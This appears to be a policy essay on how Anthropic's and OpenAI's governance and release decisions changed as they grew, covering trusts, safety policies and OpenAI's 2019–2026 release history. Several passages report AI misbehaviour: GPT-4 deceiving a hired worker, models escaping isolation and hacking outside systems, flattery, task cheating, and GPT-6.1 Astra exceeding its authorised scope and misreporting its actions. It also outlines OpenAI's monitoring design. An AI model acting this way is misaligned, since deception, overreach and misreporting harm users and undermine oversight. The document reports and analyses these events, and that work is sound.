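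The committee's independence is limited, though. All the foundation's directors except the committee's chair also sit on the company's board, so most of them are supervising themselves. They also decide how the foundation gives away money, and will have more to give if the company does well. The attorneys general may lack the staff or political support to challenge one of America's most valuable companies about a technical judgement.

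### The amoral-drift argument

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's original argument about "amoral drift" concerned ordinary listed companies. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100, and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to cut spending on safety, which would do $30 of harm per share to other people. Someone who owned the whole company and cared about that harm would refuse. But a shareholder with a tiny fraction of the votes will almost never decide the outcome, so they may as well take the extra $10. If everyone reasons like this, the bidder wins. The company's directors can anticipate this, so they cut safety spending themselves to keep the share price up.

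A bidder cannot take over Anthropic without its founders' agreement, or OpenAI without its foundation's. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that such companies will probably drift towards profit anyway, because they depend on people with more power than shareholders.

1. A frontier developer needs scarce talent and enormous amounts of computing.
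2. A startup cannot pay for all of this in cash and struggles to borrow, so it pays partly in shares.
3. Employees on salaries would prefer a stable company, and so would suppliers waiting for payment. Once they own shares, they have more reason to want large profits and to accept risks to get them.
4. They can cripple the company by leaving, which an ordinary shareholder can't do. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.
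5. Trusts and nonprofit boards hold back shareholders, but not employees and suppliers, so directors eventually give in to them.

The first and fourth steps are the strongest, and the events at OpenAI in November 2023 illustrate both. Employees also had a lot of money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion, nearly three times its value earlier that year.

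The second step weakens as a company grows. With the money from its listing, Anthropic can pay new staff and suppliers in cash, at least for now. But many of its employees already own shares, and they will still care about the share price even though the company is now rich.

The third step is the most doubtful. Shares give employees a reason to want profit, but employees may also care about safety, and researchers who are hard to replace can push for caution as well as for release. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company with more emphasis on safety. OpenAI's employees may have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they found the board's explanation inadequate, as well as for the money. A better test would be a dispute in which the directors published evidence that a model was dangerous and employees still demanded its release.

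The law is a stronger constraint than the fifth step implies. OpenAI's need for capital led it to create a profit cap, remove it and try to end the nonprofit's control, which largely fits the argument. But the attorneys general stopped it from ending that control, even though SoftBank's money depended on the restructuring.

The chapter considers two ways to weaken the link between shares and risk. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety targets, but such targets are hard to measure, and a typical award pays out after three years while some dangers might take decades to appear. It could also pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it need not repay as long as it keeps to its mission, but few investors would buy enough of them. The chapter concludes that the public should not leave the problem to companies if AI is seriously dangerous.

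### The case for trustees and founders

The best argument for the trust is that its members lose nothing if Anthropic earns less. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic presents this financial independence as a way to keep the company's governance in line with its mission. The members' power can matter even if they never use it, because a chief executive might not propose a release that the board would probably reject. Fried and Reiter also think investors would hesitate to override the trust when people were in real danger, for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

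Fried and Reiter defend limits on the trustees' power with the example of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it let an independent board choose its own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would end its Israeli licensee's right to sell the ice cream. After a long and expensive dispute, Unilever gave the licensee that right permanently, against the board's wishes. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.) Two bad outcomes, at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, are too few to show that powerful guardians usually fail, but they suggest that a board should secure the support of the people it depends on before a confrontation.

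Founders are much better placed to preserve caution. Employees who trust Amodei would probably accept a delay that he proposed, whereas OpenAI's staff rebelled against directors they barely knew. Founders with a majority of votes can also ignore a fall in the share price. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they personally gain from a risky release, though they may still want more money to give away.

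But founder control preserves the founders' preferences, which may not be cautious. Google's founders kept voting control when the company listed in 2004 with "Don't be evil" in its prospectus, and they returned to help plan its response to ChatGPT when it decided to take more risk. Anthropic's structure protects it well against impatient investors as long as its founders want to be careful. If the founders become impatient, the trust is the main internal check on them, and they can often outvote it.

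### Powers that someone has used

It helps to compare what each group may do with what it is publicly known to have done.

| Group | Power over a release | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Must approve some risk reports; elects directors | Has appointed directors, but has not publicly blocked a release |
| Anthropic's management | Decides on most releases | Withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 |
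| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Complete control | Dismissed Altman, then reinstated him |
| OpenAI's safety committee, since 2025 | Can halt any release | No publicly known halt |

OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026, but its own safety tests seem enough to explain that decision without an order from the committee. Most known cases of restraint were therefore choices by managers, who might have done the same at a company with an ordinary charter.

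The trust and the committee may still have influenced decisions in private. Sharma recommends that companies record who overrode any safety pause, and why, before the release. If companies published those records, even years later, outsiders could find out how often such bodies objected and whether the companies heeded them.

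## How did OpenAI's release decisions change as it grew?

Managers make most of the known decisions to hold back a model, and OpenAI has had the same top manager, Sam Altman, since 2019, apart from five days in 2023 after its board dismissed him. In that time it grew from about 100 people to a company that investors value at around a trillion dollars. Until 2026, it tended to spend less time testing its models as it grew, which looks like a rise in risk tolerance. In 2026 it paused training twice and cancelled a model shortly before its release. Growth explains this apparent fall in risk tolerance less well than the models themselves do, because by then they were much more dangerous and some had broken into other organisations' computers.

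The sizes in this table are approximate, and some date from a few months before or after the decision.

| Date | Decision | OpenAI's size |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | Released GPT-2 in four stages | About 100 staff and no product on sale |
| November 2022 | Released ChatGPT after about two weeks' preparation | About 375 staff and $30 million of yearly revenue |
| March 2023 | Released GPT-4 after more than six months of safety work | Valued at $29 billion |
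| May 2024 | Released GPT-4o after a reported week of tests for catastrophic risks | Valued at over $80 billion |
| April 2025 | Withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o | Valued at $300 billion |
| June 2026 | Received a government request to stagger GPT-5.6 | Valued at $852 billion |
| August 2026 | Disclosed a slowdown in training | About to seek $1.4 trillion |
| September 2026 | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Seeking at least $1.4 trillion |
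| November 2026 | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | Seeking $1.25 trillion |

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019). In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version already public. Two recent Brown University graduates had also built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing, so holding it back no longer achieved much.

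OpenAI lost almost nothing by waiting to release GPT-2, since it had no product on sale and no customers to lose. This put *C* close to zero in the rule for when waiting is worthwhile, so even a company with a high risk tolerance might have waited. OpenAI also couldn't take GPT-2 back once it had published the weights. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, it kept its main models on its own servers and could withdraw them, which made a shorter wait more reasonable.

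OpenAI's decisions about releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4 overlapped. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. In mid-November, OpenAI's leaders told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model, and ChatGPT came out 13 days later, according to Kevin Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) in the New York Times. Some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first.

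OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer. Over 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether the model could gather resources and copy itself to new computers, and concluded that it could not. In one exercise, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

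OpenAI was about the same size for both decisions, so the difference probably came from the models. It hurried out the one it found familiar and held back the one it didn't yet understand. (Some of the six months went into making GPT-4 more useful, so they weren't all caution.)

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model that could hold spoken conversations. That July, the Washington Post reported that employees had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

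OpenAI describes the testing quite differently in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, for which companies report on their safety practices. The company says more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months. Both accounts can be true, since the outside testers saw versions from different stages of training, while the rushed tests came just before the launch. But a model can change a lot in its last weeks of training, so months of testing earlier versions can't fully replace testing the final one.

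Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, resigned that month and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that there was "no proven playbook" for developing very advanced AI and that experience could help, as Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reported. They had come to believe that releasing AI to many people would expose its flaws quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that this approach also suits OpenAI commercially.

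A large company learns faster from a release than a startup does because it exposes more people to any fault. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of finding it, but among hundreds of millions of users, someone will probably run into it within hours. But learning from experience works best for faults that do little harm each time, and it is a poor way to discover that a model can help someone attack a power grid.

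By April 2025, some tests had become even shorter. The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons step by step before answering, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made it more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. That month, it also added a relative-risk clause to its safety framework.

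OpenAI also made a clear mistake that month. On 25 April it released a GPT-4o update that made the chatbot flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that its automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to let such concerns block future launches, even if it couldn't measure the problem precisely.

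The flattery episode is probably better evidence of a high risk tolerance than the shorter tests are, because OpenAI had a warning but gave more weight to users' approval. However, OpenAI may instead have underestimated how harmful a flattering chatbot could be.

### Models that could hack

OpenAI was still in a hurry in December 2025, when it declared its "code red", but its models were quickly getting better at hacking. Their score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In April 2026, two days after Anthropic said it would restrict Mythos Preview, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to offer an advanced cybersecurity product only to a small set of partners.

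In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman told staff the government would at first approve access "customer by customer." The request came out of talks with the federal offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The staggered release therefore reflects the government's risk tolerance at least as much as OpenAI's.

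The break-in at Hugging Face in July happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and did not involve a release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

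OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had underestimated what the model that escaped could do, and so wasn't monitoring it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses that it considered most dangerous. OpenAI thus misjudged the risk more than it knowingly accepted it, though it had also chosen not to monitor everything.

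### The August slowdown

After the break-in, OpenAI immediately paused research in which its advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and let each kind of work resume once it had better controls. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. It suspended any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

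On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones.

OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its research. Each time a model produces a word or part of a word, small detectors check its internal activity. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine what the model did and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should then stop the work unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

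The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covers, so a model that needs 1,000 chips for its practice tasks needs about 200 more for monitoring. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" is an overstatement, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its computing this way. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

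As a developer grows, it can spread the cost of designing the detectors over more models. But the cost of running them rises with the amount of computing, so a larger developer still pays about 20%.

The slowdown was brief. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, about a month after OpenAI's first public warning about it. GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed that month, a pace that *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls "breakneck". Astra's release shows that OpenAI was willing to release a model at the highest danger level in its own policy once it judged the safeguards good enough. But *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it alarming that people could not reliably keep track of what Astra was doing, which it describes as a "lack of monitorability".

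### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its isolated training environment. Around the same time, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

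On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in a statement quoted by Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name them, but Jain described two weaknesses, according to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*:

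- The model did not stay within the scope that users had authorised. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking, and tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways.
- It did not always report accurately what it had done.

These faults were closely related to what made the model useful. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A model that always looks for another way in when it lacks a password will finish more jobs than one that gives up, but it will finish some of them by breaking in. Giving up is safe but not very helpful, and Jain called this opposite fault "laziness".

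OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1, which was expected to handle complex work with less supervision in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, while the company was trying to raise money. Reviewers had also criticised some aspects of GPT-6 Astra that a successor might have fixed. But customers had just received three new models. OpenAI also kept GPT-6.1's base model for further research, according to Davis (2026), a newsletter writer summarising the Journal's report. Customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for an improvement, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

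The extra time may have helped. In early December, the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on tasks in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model compared. It is hard to tell how much the delay helped without GPT-6.1's score on the same tests.

It is also unclear what standard GPT-6.1 failed. Jain compared it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI may have required only that a new model be no worse than the last, instead of applying a fixed limit. If Astra already exceeded its instructions too often, a slightly better successor would pass that test and still be too dangerous. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding standard, under which developers would have to document a training run's safety before continuing it, ideally with a structured argument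 like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries.

### Three dismissed researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was reportedly told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

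Even a careful developer needs rules about confidential information, since a leaked description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But outsiders depend on evaluators such as METR to learn what a developer's tests have missed, and employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less. The messages to METR would show whether the researchers had revealed real secrets or only embarrassing facts. In either case, other employees may have become more reluctant to share bad news, which would make OpenAI's later decisions look safer than they are.

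### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In early September, Pachocki urged "extreme caution" and said he expected AI developers to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary of Pachocki's essay, OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary but could not solve the problem alone. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, read OpenAI's statements as a plea for outside help. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports. It also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, so OpenAI clearly did not intend to stop advancing AI.

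The most specific proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, came on 30 November. Signed by Altman and Brockman, it argues for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) becomes "relative to people". Those limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

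OpenAI wants to measure progress mainly by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. If *p* is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model might give the right word a probability of one in four, for a perplexity of 4.

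Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number, but Pachocki concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model more capable by letting it reason for longer. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI calculates its published scores on its own internal code, which outsiders can't check.

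Shared limits could make a developer more cautious without changing its risk tolerance. Suppose a delay would cost OpenAI $5 billion, of which $4 billion comes from customers who leave for rivals, and a serious failure would cost it $200 billion. If OpenAI waits alone, the delay has to cut the probability of failure by more than 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If its rivals wait too, the delay costs only $1 billion, and half a percentage point is enough. (A company that was losing the race might also want shared limits, for less noble reasons.)

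The proposal gives no number for the first limit and no way to enforce it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems a little harsh, since agreeing on a measurement could be a useful first step, but OpenAI would have shown more commitment by naming a threshold it would respect whatever its rivals did. In 2023, when OpenAI was much smaller, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already proposed the same basic idea of strict oversight for exceptionally powerful AI and lighter rules for everything else, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

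### Did its risk tolerance rise and then fall?

There is moderate evidence that OpenAI's tolerance for release risk rose up to 2025. The company cut the time for some tests, and its leaders seem to have fixed at least one launch date before they had the results. But the timelines for different models aren't directly comparable. GPT-2's nine months were a staged release, GPT-4's six months included product improvements, and GPT-4o's single week covered only one set of tests. Experience and automation may also have made up for some of the lost testing time.

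The evidence that OpenAI's risk tolerance fell in 2026 is weaker than it looks, because its models had changed so much. If OpenAI always accepted a 1% chance of a serious incident, a model that started with a 2% chance might need a week of work to get below that limit, while one that started at 20% might need months. OpenAI would seem far more cautious about the second model even though its tolerance was the same. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra a month after its warning, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 for behaving worse than a model already on sale.

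Growth alone doesn't explain these changes well. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between early 2023 and April 2025, while its tests got shorter. The valuation then rose less than fivefold before the company became more careful. OpenAI changed course within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, when it was hardly any bigger than before, which makes it less likely that it became more cautious because it had passed a certain size.

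OpenAI's size probably mattered indirectly. By September, it had so many users that Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* discussed whether having a billion was a disadvantage. Unlike a startup with only one model, OpenAI could also sell other models while it withheld GPT-6.1, and it had enough computing power to run the monitoring.

The incidents are the most likely immediate cause. They came just before the pauses, OpenAI cited them as a reason, and GPT-6.1 failed on the kind of behaviour they had exposed. But this explanation overlaps with growing capability, because the models could break into other systems only once they had become so capable. More capable models made accidents likely, and the accidents seem to have convinced OpenAI that it had been underestimating the risk.

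Government pressure is the next most plausible cause. It directly affected GPT-5.6, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The administration was also setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence", according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. But government pressure doesn't explain the details of the August slowdown, such as moving research into better isolated environments, which OpenAI would have had good reason to do without it.

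A shortage of computing could also have made waiting more attractive, because holding back a new model leaves more chips for customers of the old ones. However, OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models in September, so it evidently had enough computing for new products. Preparing to sell shares could have encouraged it either to release or to wait, since investors want impressive models but dislike scandals.

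Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these causes:

- OpenAI could run GPT-6.1's safety tests on its models from 2024 and 2025. If it had released models that scored just as badly while having similar abilities, its standards have probably risen.
- Testing times for its less capable models would help to separate size from danger. A company protecting its reputation should take more care over all of its products, while one reacting to dangerous abilities should mainly slow its strongest models.
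- Dated internal records could show whether staff recommended cancelling GPT-6.1 before executives discussed the White House meeting, the fundraising or the supply of chips.
- A long period without serious incidents would show whether the caution lasts. If the break-ins caused it, OpenAI may gradually shorten its tests again, even as it keeps growing.

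## How did Anthropic's commitments change as it grew?

In 2023, Anthropic promised in writing to stop developing models if its safeguards fell behind them. It dropped most of that promise in February 2026, when investors valued it at more than ninety times as much as in 2023. Six weeks later, it kept its most capable model from the public, so its releases had not obviously become riskier despite the weaker promise.

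| Date | What Anthropic promised | What it did | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nothing in writing | Kept its first Claude model from the public | About $700 million raised, nothing on sale |
| September 2023 | To pause if its safeguards fell behind | Was already selling Claude 2 | Valued at about $4 billion |
| May 2025 | The same, with fewer kinds of thief to guard against | Released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards | Valued at $61.5 billion |
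| February 2026 | To delay only in certain competitive situations | Gave staff access to Mythos Preview | Valued at $380 billion |
| April 2026 | The same, while remaining free to pause | Offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners | $16.28 billion of sales in the half-year |
| October 2026 | To let outside evaluators in | Gave six METR staff employee-like access | About to list at $1.5 trillion |

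### The first Claude

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It offered Claude to customers in March 2023, when other companies' chatbots had nearly caught up. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that month, the company thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and wasn't confident this would go well.

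Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot in 2022 is only moderate evidence of a low risk tolerance. The delay looks like a large commercial sacrifice now because ChatGPT went on to dominate the market. The sacrifice probably seemed much smaller at the time, since Anthropic had no customers to lose and nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be.

It is also unclear whether waiting slowed anyone else down. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion, one commenter credits Anthropic with passing up investment and publicity. Another guesses, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If that is right, Anthropic had already sped up the AI race by building Claude and showing it to people.

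Some people believed that Anthropic had promised more than a delay. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, argues that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and not push the frontier. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The evidence is mostly people's memories of conversations, so it is unclear whether Anthropic broke a promise or its listeners inferred one that it never quite made.

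### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six days before Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in the company. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were and set out the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* reports that Sarah Myers West, who helps run the institute, understood this to mean that Anthropic would stop building tools it could not control.

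The policy was hard to follow exactly. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk. The revised policy allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. It also stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards.

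Anthropic first had to apply its higher standard, ASL-3, in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore added classifiers to block dangerous requests and limited how fast data could leave its servers, so that stealing the model's weights would take longer. Anthropic did not need to pause, because it had the safeguards ready.

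Eight days before activating the standard, though, Anthropic had made it easier to meet. The standard had previously exempted Anthropic from protecting against insiders only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a foreign state. The revision exempted it if they were either. Both kinds of insider are very hard to stop, so the broader exemption may have been realistic. But a company that can rewrite a standard just before it applies is less bound by it than it seems. Still, the safeguards on Anthropic's best model became much stronger that month, even though its promise became slightly weaker.

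### What changed in February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet crossed the next threshold, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, but would not automatically have forced a pause.

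Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It first gave staff access to Mythos Preview the same day. This does not prove that Anthropic changed its rules for that model, because a complete rewrite presumably takes longer than it took Anthropic to notice how capable Mythos was. But Anthropic had good reason to expect, while it was changing the rules, that they would soon matter.

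Comparing Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, shows three main differences.

| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When must Anthropic stop? | Whenever it lacks the safeguards that a dangerous model requires | Only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who tell the board and trust before going ahead | The same two people, who normally tell the board and trust afterwards |
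| What difference do rivals make? | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | They determine whether Anthropic has to delay at all |

Anthropic now has to delay if it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. It also has to delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions are worse. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.

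Neither rule covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation most people worry about. The second rule stops applying if even one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic has committed to wait only when waiting would put it at relatively little disadvantage. If it is far ahead, its customers have no better alternative, and if its rivals have to be just as careful, they gain less from its delay. In other cases, it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

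The board and the trust gained some power in return. Releases justified by rivals' risks now need their approval, which the old policy did not require, and since April the trust has also been able to demand an outside review and reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Employees' access to risk reports narrowed slightly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but the July version promises them to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest.

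### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. It says that if a careful company paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models.

Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.9%. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 3.0%. But if the other three hurry to win its customers and each one's risk rises to 1.4%, the total chance is 4.1%, so the pause has made the world more dangerous. In this example, pausing backfires if it raises each rival's risk by more than about a third.

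That would be a large effect for one company's absence to have. Rivals might rush to take Anthropic's customers, but they would also face one fewer competitor, and a pause by a leading developer might persuade governments that the danger was real. Anthropic gives no estimate of these effects and acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic also found the old rules too specific. It could not say years in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough, and it now calls a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". Some of the requirements would be extremely hard to meet. Anthropic thinks a developer whose model could help invent new biological weapons would probably need security at level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research institute, which means it could stop most operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic recommends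 that level of security for the whole industry, but for itself it guarantees only its existing ASL-3 protections, extended to more kinds of misuse.

### The critics

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wants Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, the same overall grade as six months earlier, but got only a D+ for its plans to deal with threats to humanity's survival. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommended replacing verbal risk thresholds with numerical ones. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

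This criticism is more serious than the good grade might suggest. The grade compares Anthropic with its rivals, or at least looks good next to theirs, but a promise to pause matters most when the whole industry is doing something dangerous. If each company makes its caution depend on what the others do, all of them may continue even though each would rather stop.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a harsher attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that the company is racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks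 (2026), in *AISN #86*. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory of "amoral drift" in listed companies.

Anthropic (2026) announced the February change in a public post with an explanation, and old versions of the policy are still on its website, so it is unfair to say the change was made "quietly". That word would better describe the early assurances about second-best models, if Anthropic gave them.

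The charge about self-improving AI is more serious. Anthropic could reply that someone will build it anyway and that a careful company should get there first, though every developer that trusts itself can use the same argument. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warns against companies that come to believe everyone is better off if they dominate.

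The breadth of the coalition makes the statement striking but harder to interpret. Some signatories want AI development to slow down, while others want it to go as fast as possible, so they can hardly agree on what Anthropic should have done. Some also work at other AI companies. The signatories do not identify a model that Anthropic should have withheld, so the statement is mainly evidence about Anthropic's promises and ambitions.

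### Restricting Mythos

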